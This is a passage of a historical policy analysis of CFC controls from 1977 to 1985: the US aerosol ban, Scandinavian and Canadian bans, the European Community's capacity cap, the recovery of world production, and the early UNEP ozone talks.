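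The EPA prohibited companies from filling nonessential cans for export. It argued that a can sprayed abroad damaged the ozone over the United States as much as one sprayed at home, and said that it also wanted to emphasise American concern about emissions worldwide. The export ban was unusual because the act normally exempted exports unless they posed an unreasonable risk within the United States.

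The export rule had two large gaps. First, companies could still sell CFCs in bulk to foreign can-fillers. The EPA believed little of the gas it allowed companies to export went into sprays, and said it would reconsider if the trade grew. Second, the EPA's export rule did not apply to cosmetics, which made up most of the market, and the FDA's statute exempted some exports. Neither agency settled whether a company could still fill hairspray cans for sale abroad. The FDA also said it had no power over the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, which could keep making CFC sprays wherever local law allowed.

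### What the agencies expected it to cost

In 1977 the EPA estimated that the aerosol industry would lose between $169 million and $267 million a year for four years. Consumers would save between $58 million and $240 million a year, because sprays and other products without CFCs typically cost 8 to 19 cents less. According to the CPSC announcement, between a third and a half of the 2.4 billion cans sold each year were affected. Multiplying that number of cans by the price difference gives between $64 million and $228 million, which is close to the savings estimate.

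Subtracting the savings from the losses gives a range from a net cost of $209 million a year to a net gain of $71 million. Some of this money was a transfer between companies and shoppers. The FDA expected competition to make cosmetics companies pass the savings on to shoppers, but noted that if companies kept the money, their losses would be smaller and the total effect about the same.

Despite the lower prices, some people had been willing to pay more for a fine, dry spray and would lose that choice. The FDA accepted that this was a real loss and used the industry's lost sales, which it put at more than $200 million, as a rough measure. It expected the loss to shrink as substitutes improved. In the short term, even pumps were scarce. American factories could make about 300 million a year, though they might be able to double their output annually. The FDA suggested that customers reuse the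 pump and buy only the refill.

The FDA expected about 1,700 people to lose their jobs during the phase-out, mostly in companies that made valves and containers or filled cans. New jobs making other kinds of packaging would offset some of those losses.

The cost estimates were low partly because many companies had already switched from CFCs. According to the EPA's rule, CFCs propelled only a fifth of aerosol products by 1978, down from half five years earlier. The agency acknowledged that an earlier ban would have cost much more.

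The design of the ban also kept costs down. The agencies could exempt products that had an important use and no workable substitute, and they postponed any decision on the harder cases of refrigeration, air conditioning and foam. The ban therefore applied mainly to products that people could replace cheaply.

The 1978 ban is a poor guide to whether a government will accept a costly restriction for a global benefit. It asked consumers to give up very little and, on the highest estimate, saved them about a dollar a head each year. The ban does show that regulators could impose losses on a well-organised industry before anyone had measured the damage. It offers almost no evidence on whether they would have done so if households had faced higher bills for refrigerators or food.

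### How far American use fell

The EPA later estimated that the ban had cut the use of CFCs in aerosols by about 95% and total American CFC consumption by nearly half. In 1977 the agencies had expected the ban to remove about 60% of American CFC emissions. The last two figures are compatible because sprays release their gas at once, and so accounted for a larger share of emissions than of consumption.

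However, the EPA overstated the ban's effect. Sprays used just over half of American CFCs in the mid-1970s, so cutting that use by 95% could eliminate nearly half of total consumption only if the EPA was measuring from that earlier level and counting the voluntary cuts.

A 95% cut from the 1973 level of 511 million pounds would leave about 26 million pounds a year. Releases had already fallen to about 300 million pounds by 1977, so only a little over half of the total reduction came after that year.

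## Bans in Scandinavia and Canada, and the European Community's smaller cut, 1978–1982

By 1981 Sweden, Canada and Norway had joined the United States in banning CFCs from most spray cans. The European Economic Community, the ten-country forerunner of the European Union, had not. Its refusal mattered because its factories made 43% of the world's CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1978. It settled for a 30% cut in CFC use in aerosols and a limit on those factories' production capacity.

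### In what sense Sweden was first

Sweden announced its ban on 23 January 1978, according to EarthSky's *Sweden went 1st in banning aerosol sprays on January 23, 1978*. It was the first country to reach a final decision, but the American agencies had already announced their plans in October 1976 and proposed rules in 1977. They published their final rules 53 days after Sweden's announcement.

Sweden's ban also started later. When the American phase-out began on 15 October 1978, the EPA noted that Sweden's ban would not begin until 30 June 1979. By then, all three American deadlines had passed and Oregon's ban had been in force for more than two years. Sweden's decision therefore could not have prompted the American ban. The American proposals may have encouraged Sweden, but the dates alone cannot show that.

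Canada began with voluntary cuts. According to the EPA, it had reduced spray products by October 1978 and was still working on regulations. Some time after December 1979, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of national legislators, adopted a text welcoming the steps that Canada, Norway and Sweden were taking or preparing against CFCs in spray cans. The assembly also praised the Netherlands, which at that point required only a label. None of the measures it welcomed in these countries dealt with foam or refrigeration.

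Sweden and Norway almost certainly made no CFCs, so a ban in either country could hurt companies that filled aerosol cans but put no domestic CFC factory at risk. The evidence is indirect. *Chlorofluorocarbons on the Environment* (1980), by the European Commission, the Community's executive, lists the countries where companies reporting to the American chemical industry's trade association made CFCs. Neither Sweden nor Norway is on the list. The Commission's *Third Revised Draft Protocol on Chlorofluorocarbons* (1985) states that the association's figures covered every producer in western Europe.

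Canada did make CFCs, in plants owned by subsidiaries of foreign companies. Its ban is better evidence than Sweden's or Norway's that a government would act against its own producers, although those producers could still sell CFCs for other uses.

### Denmark had no ban until 1987

Denmark, which was both a Scandinavian country and a member of the Community, did not order a ban on CFC sprays until 29 November 1984, although some lists wrongly include it among the early bans. The notice repealing the order, no. 571, confirms the date (Miljø- og Fødevareministeriet's *Bekendtgørelse om ophævelse af bekendtgørelse om anvendelse af driv- og opløsningsmidler* (2017)). According to Miljøstyrelsen's *Recent Research Results and Ongoing and Planned Research Programmes* (1986), a statement from the Danish environment agency to an international ozone committee, the ban took effect for fully halogenated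 CFCs only in 1987. That was eight years after Sweden's ban began.

The Danish order listed the propellants and solvents that companies could put in aerosol cans, whereas the American rules defined what was illegal. CFCs were not on the Danish list, so the order closed a gap in the American rules, which still allowed cans to contain CFC solvents.

Denmark's early progress may explain the confusion. Its government told the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) that CFC use in aerosols had fallen from 1,824 tonnes in 1976 to 952 tonnes in 1979. This 48% drop came without a ban and far exceeded the 30% cut that the Community required by the end of 1981. The figures come from UNEP's *A Review of Government Responses to Governing Council Decision 8/7B and 9/13B* (1982). But over the same three years, Danish use of CFCs rose by 18% in cooling and 14% in foam, so total use fell by only 8%.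 By 1979 foam accounted for about half of Danish CFC use, more than twice as much as sprays.

Other governments without a ban reported similar falls. Switzerland had no law allowing it to restrict CFCs, so officials negotiated with the aerosol industry, which used 35% less of them in 1980 than in 1977. In New Zealand, aerosol use roughly halved between 1974 and 1979, though one company was missing from the later figures. These falls suggest that the bans did not cause all of the decline in the countries that had them.

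### The Community's two Decisions

The Commission proposed a freeze on CFC production capacity in 1977. The European Parliament (1977) considered an amendment that would also have prohibited new products hazardous to health. In May 1978 the Council, in which national ministers vote on Community laws, adopted a resolution (text on EU Monitor). The Council asked that capacity for CFC-11 and CFC-12 not be increased and encouraged aerosol and foam makers to look for alternatives. The resolution was not binding and set no target for aerosols.

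Ministers agreed on a binding measure on 17 December 1979 and formally adopted it the following March as Decision 80/372/EEC. The text, the Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 26 March 1980 concerning chlorofluorocarbons in the environment* (1980), contains two main obligations:

- Member states had to ensure that industry on their territory did not increase its capacity to produce CFC-11 and CFC-12.
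- By 31 December 1981, industry in each state had to use at least 30% less of these two gases to fill aerosol cans than it had in 1976.

The aerosol rule applied to filling cans, not selling them, so a shop could import CFC hairspray without affecting its country's total. Unlike the American rules, which covered every fully halogenated CFC, it covered only two, so a company could in principle have switched to CFC-114. The Commission saw little sign of this, since no other fluorocarbon was yet suitable for large-scale general use. According to Britain's reply to UNEP, European manufacturers had agreed to monitor their output of CFC-113 and CFC-114 and to tell the Commission if it exceeded a certain level.

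The Council adopted the Decision under Article 235 of the Community's treaty, which it used when no other article gave it the power to act. Article 235 required a unanimous vote, so any of the five countries that made CFCs (France, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom) could have blocked the measure.

The 1980 Decision froze capacity without defining it. More than two years later, the Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 15 November 1982 on the consolidation of precautionary measures* (82/795/EEC, 1982) defined it as the amount a plant can make in 24 hours of continuous running, multiplied by the number of days a year it can normally run. By this definition, the Community's ten producers had a total capacity of 480,000 tonnes a year, with an average of 332 working days. The total included production lines that made CFC-11 and CFC-12 for only part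 of the year.

The Community published no limits for individual countries or companies. Britain told UNEP that it could not break down the total because Community rules protected commercial secrets. Outsiders could therefore compare the Community's output with the overall figure but not check whether any one country had expanded.

The Council dropped one of the Commission's ideas. In the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the consolidation of precautionary measures* (1981), aerosol use could not rise above its actual 1981 level, which the Commission expected to be more than 30% below the 1976 figure. It was right about that, since Britain put the reduction for Europe as a whole at about 35%. But the final Decision left out the new ceiling, so fillers could legally have gone back to 70% of the 1976 level, an increase of almost 9,000 tonnes a year. (In 1985 the Commission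 claimed that the Community's rules did prevent any rise above 1981 levels, which was true of its proposal but not of the law.)

The 1982 Decision set no limits for foam, refrigeration or solvents. It required governments to cooperate with the Commission on reducing losses and developing better technology.

### A cut that had mostly happened

The Commission published sales figures three months after the Council adopted the first Decision. They cover CFC-11 and CFC-12 from Community producers:

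| Use | 1976 (tonnes) | 1979 (tonnes) | Change (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Aerosols | 176,914 | 136,552 | −22.8 |
| Foam plastics | 42,154 | 55,788 | +32.3 |
| Refrigeration | 20,773 | 20,300 | −2.3 |
| Other uses, including solvents | 4,178 | 6,921 | +65.7 |
| Exports outside the Community | 83,578 | 81,636 | −2.3 |
| Total sales | 327,597 | 301,197 | −8.1 |

A 30% cut in aerosol use meant a reduction of about 53,000 tonnes. Sales had fallen by about 40,000 tonnes by 1979, so roughly three-quarters of the cut was complete before the Decision was adopted. Industry had two years to make the rest, a further fall of only 9% from the 1979 level.

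Sales of CFCs for aerosols in the Community fell by 15% between 1976 and 1978, but the number of cans that Community factories filled fell by only 2%. Many companies were gradually mixing propane or butane into their CFC propellant. Production of hairsprays, deodorants and antiperspirants, which contained a lot of CFC, also fell, while production of household sprays rose. The Commission could not say how much of the reduction each change explained.

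Some of the early fall in aerosol sales may still have been a response to policy. Companies knew from the 1978 resolution that governments wanted alternatives, and that December the member states told an international conference in Munich that they favoured a significant reduction. Even so, meeting the target required little more than continuing the existing trend. Sales fell by an average of about 13,000 tonnes a year between 1976 and 1979, and another year at that rate would have met the target.

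### Why the Community did not ban sprays

European producers depended on sprays far more than their competitors did. In 1978, aerosols accounted for 65% of the CFCs sold within the Community and refrigeration for 9%. Among the other companies in the international statistics, the shares were 37% and 39%. One reason for the difference is that American aerosol use had already fallen sharply. But a ban would have eliminated the main use of CFCs in Europe, while the United States banned a use that was already shrinking.

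European CFC factories also had more capacity than they needed. Aerosols within the Community accounted for 45% of CFC production in 1979. If CFC sales for sprays had stopped that year and nothing had replaced them, output would have fallen from about 304,000 tonnes to 168,000, which was 35% of the capacity the Council later recorded. The Commission warned that a cut much larger than 30% would probably cause social and economic problems for producers and related industries. Italy was especially worried about its mines for fluorspar, the mineral that supplied the fluorine in CFCs.

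Exports made up 27% of producers' sales and had held up much better than aerosol sales at home. A capacity cap did not restrict exports as long as factories had spare capacity. The Community's share of world production also rose from 41% to 43% between 1976 and 1978 as American output fell.

Companies that filled spray cans had to spend heavily on safety if they converted a plant to flammable propane or butane, and local rules could make conversion impossible in a town. The Commission expected small fillers to suffer most and some to close. It named Denmark as one of the countries where every filler was fairly small, yet Denmark later banned CFC sprays.

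British and French doubts about the science supported the same conclusion. The two leading American estimates now put the eventual ozone loss at around 16.5% if emissions continued at the mid-1970s rate, and British models gave similar results, between 11% and 16%. But British scientists did not trust either the American or the British models, because the simplified calculations left out important movements of the atmosphere. In their own Harwell model, changing one poorly known figure for how gases mix vertically could move the predicted loss from 6% to 22%.

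American and British estimates differed more on how much extra ultraviolet radiation a loss of ozone would let through. The Americans estimated that a 16% loss would increase the damaging ultraviolet radiation reaching the ground at middle latitudes by 44%. A British report estimated that a 13% loss would increase radiation at the wavelengths that cause sunburn by only 12%. For a similar loss of ozone, the British therefore expected about a third as much extra radiation.

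Measurements had not settled the matter either. Ozone over the northern hemisphere had tended to increase since 1963, for unknown reasons. British and especially French estimates suggested that an average fall of 2% would be detectable, whereas the Americans put the threshold at 5%. If the Europeans were right, measurements might test the models fairly soon, which was an argument for waiting. The British also calculated that stopping all emissions in 1983 instead of 1979 would raise the maximum ozone loss only from 0.5% to 0.6%.

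Guy Brasseur, who reviewed this research for the Commission, concluded that governments could reasonably wait five years. But he doubted the wait would settle much, because the problems with the models would take longer to solve. In 1976, the American National Academy of Sciences had made a better case for delay, since it expected two years of measurements to reduce the uncertainty considerably.

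The industry's position explains the Community's choice of a capacity cap better than doubts about the science do. A cap well above current output protected factories and exports, and the aerosol target followed a decline already under way. Scientific doubt can explain why the Community did less than the United States, but a government unsure of the models could just as easily have adopted a weaker aerosol ban, with more exemptions or a later start. In 1981 the Commission described the policy as a balance between preventing harm and protecting industry and employment.

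There is less evidence about what each government wanted. In June 1978 a British minister told Parliament that the government had no proposals to restrict CFC sprays and would decide after a review later that year (Hansard (1978)). Four days after the ministers' agreement of December 1979, another British minister said that there were no other plans for the Community to reduce CFC production or use, though the Council would keep the matter under consideration (Hansard (1979)). Both statements are as consistent with scientific caution as with a wish to protect British factories.

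### How much growth the capacity cap allowed

A freeze on capacity sounds like a freeze on production, but it works as one only if factories are already running flat out. In 1985 the Commission said that Community plants were running at about 65% of capacity. If they had then used all of it, output would have grown by

1 ÷ 0.65 − 1 = 0.54, or 54%.

With capacity of 480,000 tonnes, output at the time would have been about 312,000 tonnes, leaving about 168,000 tonnes of capacity unused. This unused capacity was more than three times the 30% aerosol cut and nearly as much as all the CFC used in Community sprays in 1976. Producers could have replaced every tonne lost in aerosols with sales for foam or export and still been far below the limit.

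The result changes little with the year chosen. Output in 1979 was 63% of recorded capacity, which would have allowed growth of 58%. The Commission used a figure of 55% in its calculations.

The Commission saw no danger in this much growth. The latest scientific assessment, from October 1984, projected little change in total ozone over the next few decades unless CFC production rose several-fold, so the Commission argued that even world capacity could safely be 1.55 times current output. It expected the Community's own limit to start restricting producers by about 2000, or sooner if exports grew. The argument depended heavily on models whose reliability Europeans had questioned five years earlier. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole three months after the Commission made this argument.

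### What each design left free to grow

The American ban and the Community's Decisions had nearly opposite gaps:

| | American aerosol ban | Community Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 and CFC-12 in sprays | Almost all uses banned | Up to 70% of the 1976 level |
| Foam, refrigeration and solvents | No limit | No separate limit |
| Bulk exports | No limit | Only within total capacity |
| Imported CFC sprays | Banned for products under EPA control | No limit |
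| Other fully halogenated CFCs | Banned as propellants | No limit |
| Total production | No limit | 480,000 tonnes of capacity |

The Commission later argued for a cap against the governments that wanted an international aerosol ban. It said a ban only delays the problem, because other uses keep growing until they replace the lost sales. On the Commission's own figures, a ban on all CFC sprays at the end of 1979 would have left about 165,000 tonnes of sales for other uses and export. If those sales had grown by 3% a year, a rate the Commission used in its projections, total sales would have returned to their 1979 level around 2000 and reached 480,000 tonnes around 2016.

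Faster growth would have shortened the delay. Sales within the Community for uses other than sprays rose by about 7% a year between 1976 and 1979. If they had kept growing at that rate while exports stayed flat, the total would have recovered by about 1993 and reached the cap around 2001.

So the Commission was right that an aerosol ban could not hold production down forever. But on these assumptions, the ban would have allowed less production than the cap for at least two decades, and perhaps more than three. These gases last about a century in the air, so it helps to emit less of them while companies look for substitutes. The ban would also have given governments time to deal with foam and refrigeration, if they had chosen to use it.

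A cap had advantages. Officials had to monitor ten producers instead of thousands of users, and companies could decide which uses were worth keeping. In principle, a cap would also have made CFCs scarcer and more expensive as demand grew, encouraging people to recycle or replace them. But it could not make CFCs scarcer while a third of capacity was idle.

The Community could have kept the advantages by capping production at its existing level instead of capping production capacity. CFC use in foam and refrigeration could then have grown only by as much as aerosol use fell. The Council acknowledged in the preamble to a 1991 regulation (EUR-Lex) that the two Decisions had been "of limited effect".

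## Why world CFC production recovered after the aerosol cuts, 1978–1986

Companies sold more CFCs for foam, refrigeration and cleaning, which neither the American ban nor the European capacity cap prevented. World production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 fell by about a quarter between 1974 and 1982, but by 1986 it had returned to its 1976 level.

### The production figures

The longest series comes from the manufacturers. AFEAS's *Annual Global Fluorocarbon Production*, the record of a research programme that CFC producers funded, gives these totals:

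| Thousand tonnes | CFC-11 and CFC-12 | CFC-113 | All three |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1974 | 813 | – | – |
| 1976 | 751 | – | – |
| 1978 | 681 | – | – |
| 1980 | 640 | 104 | 744 |
| 1982 | 599 | 113 | 712 |
| 1984 | 694 | 171 | 866 |
| 1986 | 749 | 197 | 945 |

In 1986, output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 was still 8% below the 1974 peak. AFEAS gives no annual figures for the solvent CFC-113 before 1980. If companies made no more of it in 1974 than in 1980, total output of the three gases in 1986 was at least 3% above its 1974 level.

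The series leaves out the Soviet Union, eastern Europe and China. It is based on questionnaires from about twenty companies. Accountants compiled the answers for the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1981 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1982) but did not check them. To estimate the missing production, the association assumed that Soviet output had kept growing by 18% a year, the rate in published figures for 1968–1975. It added 15% for eastern Europe and assumed that China made nothing. On that basis, producers outside the survey made about 121,000 tonnes in 1981, or 16% of the world total, up from 5% in 1974. Including them reduces the fall in world production between 1974 and 1981 from 21% to 11%.

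These estimates are shaky. The Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1980 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1981) averaged the companies' own guesses about these countries. When the method changed a year later, the estimate of the countries' total CFC-12 production up to 1980 rose by almost half, and the estimate for CFC-11 fell by almost half. Still, Soviet and east European output needed to grow by only about 8% a year after 1975 for world production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 to pass its 1974 level in 1986. That is less than half the earlier Soviet growth rate, so output may well have grown that fast.

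American figures are less complete. The United States made roughly 385,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1973, and about 230,000 tonnes of that went into sprays. Blum's *Statement at International Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons* (1980) puts 1979 production at about 551 million pounds, or 250,000 tonnes. If the ban cut aerosol use by 95%, sprays accounted for about 12,000 tonnes of that. Other uses would then have grown from about 155,000 tonnes to nearly 240,000 in six years, although the 1979 total probably also includes CFC-113.

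According to EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993), American use had passed "pre-1974 levels" by 1985 and made up 29% of world consumption. Those two claims are hard to reconcile, because even if Soviet output had kept growing at 18% a year, 29% of world production in 1985 would be about 330,000 tonnes, well below the 1973 figure. American use had clearly grown since the ban, but it had probably not regained its earlier peak.

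### Which uses grew

Companies reported their aerosol sales separately only from 1976. Adding UNFCCC's *CFC-11 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002) to UNFCCC's *CFC-12 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002) gives the division for both gases:

| Thousand tonnes | 1976 | 1982 | 1986 | Change, 1976–86 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Aerosols | 432 | 208 | 224 | −208 |
| Refrigeration and air conditioning | 155 | 180 | 224 | +69 |
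| Closed-cell foam | 59 | 118 | 168 | +109 |
| Open-cell foam | 53 | 59 | 86 | +32 |
| Other | 52 | 34 | 47 | −5 |
| Total | 751 | 599 | 749 | −2 |

Over ten years, annual CFC use in sprays fell by 208,000 tonnes, while all other uses combined grew by 206,000. Foam accounted for more than two-thirds of that growth. CFC use in closed-cell foam, which insulates well because it traps the gas in its bubbles, nearly tripled. Rabin's *EPA Regulation of Chlorofluorocarbons* listed the foam products involved: rigid insulation for buildings and refrigerated transport, softer foam for furniture and car seats, and polystyrene cups, egg cartons and fast-food wrappers.

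The tables do not separate car air conditioners from other cooling equipment, but sales of CFC-12 for all cooling rose by 55%. CFC-113 grew fastest, by 90% between 1980 and 1986. Electronics and aerospace companies valued it for cleaning circuit boards and precision instruments.

CFC use in foreign sprays did not rise to offset the American cuts. Subtracting the EPA's figures for American sprays from the world total leaves about 215,000 tonnes for sprays elsewhere in 1977 and about 212,000 in 1986. The leakage was therefore from one use to another, and any movement between countries was too small to show in these figures. World aerosol use fell by only about half, partly because the Council of the European Communities had required a cut of 30%. If the actual reduction was 35%, as Britain reported, the Community's sprays still used about 115,000 tonnes in 1981, roughly half of the reported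 world total for sprays.

### How quickly growth can offset a cut

A simple illustration shows how the offset works. Suppose sprays account for half of all CFC use and a ban cuts that half by 90%. Total use drops at once to 55% of its old level. If all other uses then grow at a steady rate g, the old total returns after t years, where

0.05 + 0.5 × (1 + g)^t = 1, so (1 + g)^t = 1.9.

If other uses grow 7% a year, production recovers in about nine and a half years, and at 5% it takes about thirteen. The ban already removes nearly all aerosol use, so only slower growth in the other uses can delay the recovery by much.

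The world differed from this picture in both respects. Sprays accounted for 58% of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1976, and this use fell gradually, ending 48% lower in 1986. Other uses grew by an average of 5.1% a year. These differences roughly cancelled out, and the total returned to its 1976 level in ten years.

Growth was also uneven. Non-aerosol use rose by about 8% a year from 1976 to 1978 and by only 1% a year over the next four years, including a drop of 6% in 1982, when much of the industrial world was in recession. It then rose by almost 8% a year until 1986. In June 1980 the research institute RAND had forecast American growth of 7% a year, which Rabin cited alongside an industry-based estimate of 9% abroad. Both figures would have seemed far too high in 1982 but much more reasonable by 1986.

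### The EPA's proposal to freeze production

The US government had meant to regulate more than sprays. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1977 directed the EPA to regulate unreasonable dangers to the stratosphere from any source. In April 1980 Blum announced that the United States would propose holding CFC production at its 1979 level. On 7 October the EPA published an advance notice inviting comment before it drafted a rule.

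In its notice, the EPA considered waiting, a freeze and a large reduction. Rabin, a law professor who had just spent a year at the agency, explained why it leaned towards the freeze. The United States now produced only about a third of world emissions. The agency calculated that an immediate American cut of 70% would lower the eventual ozone loss only from 32% to 26% if other countries did nothing and emissions levelled off in 1990. It also feared that a large unilateral cut would lead foreign producers to think the problem had shrunk. But doing nothing would give them an excuse to do the same. So it proposed to freeze American production first and make deeper cuts only when other producing countries took corresponding steps.

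The EPA favoured enforcing the freeze with tradable permits. It would issue a fixed number, counting each gas by its chlorine content, and let companies trade them. Like any cap on producers, this would leave the CFCs to the uses people valued most, and officials would need to check only five companies' sales records. RAND had found that the main alternative, technical standards for each industry, would cost about twice as much for the same reduction. Standards would also not have covered car air conditioning and building insulation, and total use would have kept growing.

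A freeze looked cheap by some measures. Another RAND study, *Economic Impact Assessment of a Chlorofluorocarbon Production Cap* (Palmer and Quinn 1981), estimated that it would cost the economy between $275 million and $342 million in total, depending on how soon companies adopted methods that saved CFCs. Up to 2,000 people might lose their jobs, mostly in foam packaging, compared with the about 1,700 job losses the FDA had expected from the aerosol ban.

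Fixing the supply of CFCs while demand grew would raise the price of every pound, including the pounds companies kept using. Palmer and Quinn expected these higher prices to transfer as much as $4 billion, up to twelve times the economic cost, from companies that used CFCs and their customers to other parts of the economy. The money would go to the government if it auctioned the permits, or to producers if it gave the permits to them. Either way, thousands of firms making foam, refrigerators and electronics had a reason to object, even if they could easily adapt. Companies that filled spray cans had also faced conversion costs, but their replacement gases were cheaper than CFCs.

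The technical options for cutting emissions were also less straightforward for other CFC uses than for sprays. In *Technical Options for Reducing Chlorofluorocarbon Emissions*, Mooz, Dole and colleagues (1982) examined about 100 options for these uses, including different chemicals, recovery equipment and better working practices. They judged that nine could go ahead without serious national economic effects.

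DuPont helped producers and users form an alliance against the proposal. The chemical industry still wanted no new limits until someone had measured a significant loss of ozone. Rabin answered that by then it might be too late. The federal task force had made much the same argument in 1975.

Ronald Reagan won the presidential election four weeks after the notice appeared. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, his administration did not favor extending the controls. The EPA let the proposal lapse, and an environmental lawsuit later revived the question.

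### The ozone estimates fall

In late 1979 the National Academy of Sciences had estimated that CFC releases at the 1977 level would eventually destroy 16.5% of the ozone layer, with a 95% confidence range of 5% to 28%. If releases grew by 7% a year, the Academy put the chance of losing more than 30% at three in four. These figures were the scientific basis for the EPA's proposal.

Estimates of ozone loss then fell. By January 1981, as Rabin noted, newer measurements of reaction rates implied a loss of about 10% at the same level of emissions. Maxwell and Briscoe cite Academy reports from 1982 and 1983 that estimated a loss of only 2% to 4%, entirely below the range the Academy had given with 95% confidence a few years before.

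The lower estimates weakened the case for a freeze, but I doubt they killed it.

In early 1981 the expected ozone loss was still about 10%, higher than the 7% that had been enough for federal agencies to act against sprays in 1976. The change of administration and the cost to CFC users therefore explain why the proposal stalled that year better than the science alone does. Later estimates help explain why nobody in government revived it.

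The estimates also assumed constant emissions. That seemed safe in 1982, when production was at its lowest in more than a decade, but production began growing again in 1983. The forecast had also fallen from 16.5% to 3% in about four years, mostly because chemists had remeasured a few reactions, so the new figure might have been too low.

### Lost pressure or bought time

Maxwell and Briscoe report that public interest and press attention faded once CFCs had gone from American spray cans. The ban may therefore have done harm by calming the public while leaving half the problem in place. The timing fits, but the EPA did not lose interest, and proposed a freeze on all uses within about two and a half years of the ban. The fading of public concern also coincided with a new administration, a recession and lower estimates of ozone loss, so the ban's effect is hard to separate from theirs.

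Public pressure might not have carried over to the other uses anyway. In 1975 shoppers could switch from aerosol hairspray to a pump bottle, but they could not easily boycott refrigerator insulation or the solvent used to clean a circuit board. The European Community never banned CFC sprays, so its public had no ban to reassure it, yet the Community did not limit CFCs in foam or refrigeration either. This comparison is weak evidence, because Europeans had been less alarmed to begin with.

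The case that the cuts gained time is stronger. If sprays had kept using CFCs at the 1976 rate, they would have used about 1.9 million tonnes more over the next ten years, or two and a half times the world's reported output in 1976. Growth in foam and refrigeration did not cancel out this reduction, since with the same growth but no fall in aerosol use, production in 1986 would have been 28% higher.

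The American ban caused only part of the fall in CFC use in sprays. It prevented the use of roughly 1 million tonnes by the end of 1986 if companies would otherwise have kept using as much CFC in sprays as they did in 1977, and less if they would have kept switching to cheaper gases. Even half that amount is a lot for a measure that cost so little. But governments made poor use of the time this gained, and DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes.

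Moving early had one disadvantage that few people could have foreseen in 1978. The Montreal Protocol later required equal percentage cuts from each country's 1986 level. Hammitt (2009) points out in *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* that by then the United States had already made most of its cheap aerosol cuts and could not count them, while Europe could still meet part of its obligation by taking CFCs out of spray cans. Those remaining cuts were probably easy, since sales figures show that reported world use in aerosols fell by 78% between 1986 and 1990.

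## International talks from the 1977 World Plan of Action to the 1985 Vienna Convention

Governments discussed CFCs for eight years before signing the Vienna Convention in March 1985, and the convention did not limit CFCs. The first meetings produced a research programme and several non-binding appeals to reduce CFC use. Formal negotiations began in 1982. Negotiators agreed on most of the convention, but not on the separate protocol that would have set limits. Countries that had banned CFC sprays wanted others to cut aerosol use too, while the European Community wanted others to copy its cap on production capacity.

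### The Washington meeting of March 1977

UNEP's Governing Council, the group of governments that sets its programme, decided in April 1976 to call a meeting on ozone. According to the official proceedings, *The Ozone Layer*, edited by Biswas (1979), participants were instructed to review the subject, list current and planned research, and agree on who would do what.

Thirty-two countries sent representatives to Washington from 1 to 9 March 1977. About half sent only diplomats from their embassies or UN missions, and Japan, a major CFC producer, is not on the list of participants. Three people came from chemical companies: a chemist from Hoechst in the West German delegation, a manager from ICI in the British one, and a representative of the American company Pennwalt, who attended for the International Chamber of Commerce.

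The meeting adopted the World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer, a list of 21 research tasks. The text, UNEP's *World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer* (1981), names a lead agency for each. The main assignments were:

- **World Meteorological Organization:** measuring ozone and sunlight, studying the chemistry, improving the models and investigating effects on climate.
- **World Health Organization:** collecting skin cancer statistics and studying how ultraviolet light harms people.
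- **Food and Agriculture Organization:** studying effects on crops, animals and ecosystems, including plankton.
- **UNEP, with the International Chamber of Commerce and others:** gathering figures on the production, use and emission of substances that could affect ozone.

UNEP also coordinated the whole programme. The plan contained no controls. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1977)387* (1977), participants at the meeting did not discuss controls, though they thought possible methods of control were worth studying.

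One reason the World Plan of Action did not propose controls is that its drafters had not been asked to. UNEP had called in 1976 for an examination of whether national or international controls were needed, according to NOAA's *Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer*, but the instructions in the proceedings mention only research and information. The World Plan gives another reason, which is that existing data were too poor to assess either the damage from ozone loss or the cost of preventing it. The agencies that received the tasks also had no power to regulate industry. Almost any government could accept a research plan, including those that did not want limits.

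### The Coordinating Committee on the Ozone Layer

To oversee the plan, UNEP set up the Coordinating Committee on the Ozone Layer, which first met in Geneva in November 1977. By 1981, its members included 16 governments, several international bodies and, for industry, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, according to UNEP's *Towards an Ozone Convention* (1981). India, Kenya and Venezuela were the only developing countries. No environmental campaign group was a member.

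The committee met about once a year and published an assessment that its members agreed by consensus. This consensus was more useful because industry took part. In October 1981 the committee concluded that a risk of ozone depletion from CFCs was "still most likely", and the manufacturers' association agreed. The chemical industry could still argue that the risk did not justify limits, but it had accepted a joint statement that the risk existed.

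The assessments predicted less ozone loss over time, as the American estimates did. In November 1979 the committee expected continued CFC-11 and CFC-12 releases at the 1977 rate to destroy about 15% of the ozone layer eventually. UNEP's *Report of the Fourth Session* (1980) lowered this to 10%, mainly because chemists had remeasured how fast the hydroxyl radical reacts with nitric acid. The 1981 assessment gave a range of 5% to 10%, which reflected disagreement between models. UNEP's staff explained that several groups now had models and there was no agreed way to choose between them.

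The committee did narrow the dispute between British and American experts over how much extra ultraviolet radiation thinner ozone would let through. In 1980, with British members present, it estimated an increase of between 1.6% and about 3% for each 1% of ozone lost, at most latitudes and seasons. This was much closer to the American figure of 2.75% than to the British one of about 0.9%, although the figure depends on how the wavelengths are weighted.

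UNEP's 1981 paper used a similar range, 2% to 3.5%, and added that each 1% of extra UV-B would eventually cause at least 2% more cases of non-melanoma skin cancer. These figures imply that a 5% to 10% loss of ozone would increase cases by roughly 20% to 70%.

The committee had less success in confirming ozone loss by measurement. In 1980 it thought that scientists could detect a man-made change in total ozone only if the change reached 3% to 6%, and a year later it lowered the threshold to 2%, or possibly 4%. The models predicted a loss of less than 1% by then, so the lack of a measured decline was not evidence against them. Detection was difficult partly because some of the standard ground-based instruments differed from the reference instruments by more than 7%, and about a third of the stations did not report regularly.

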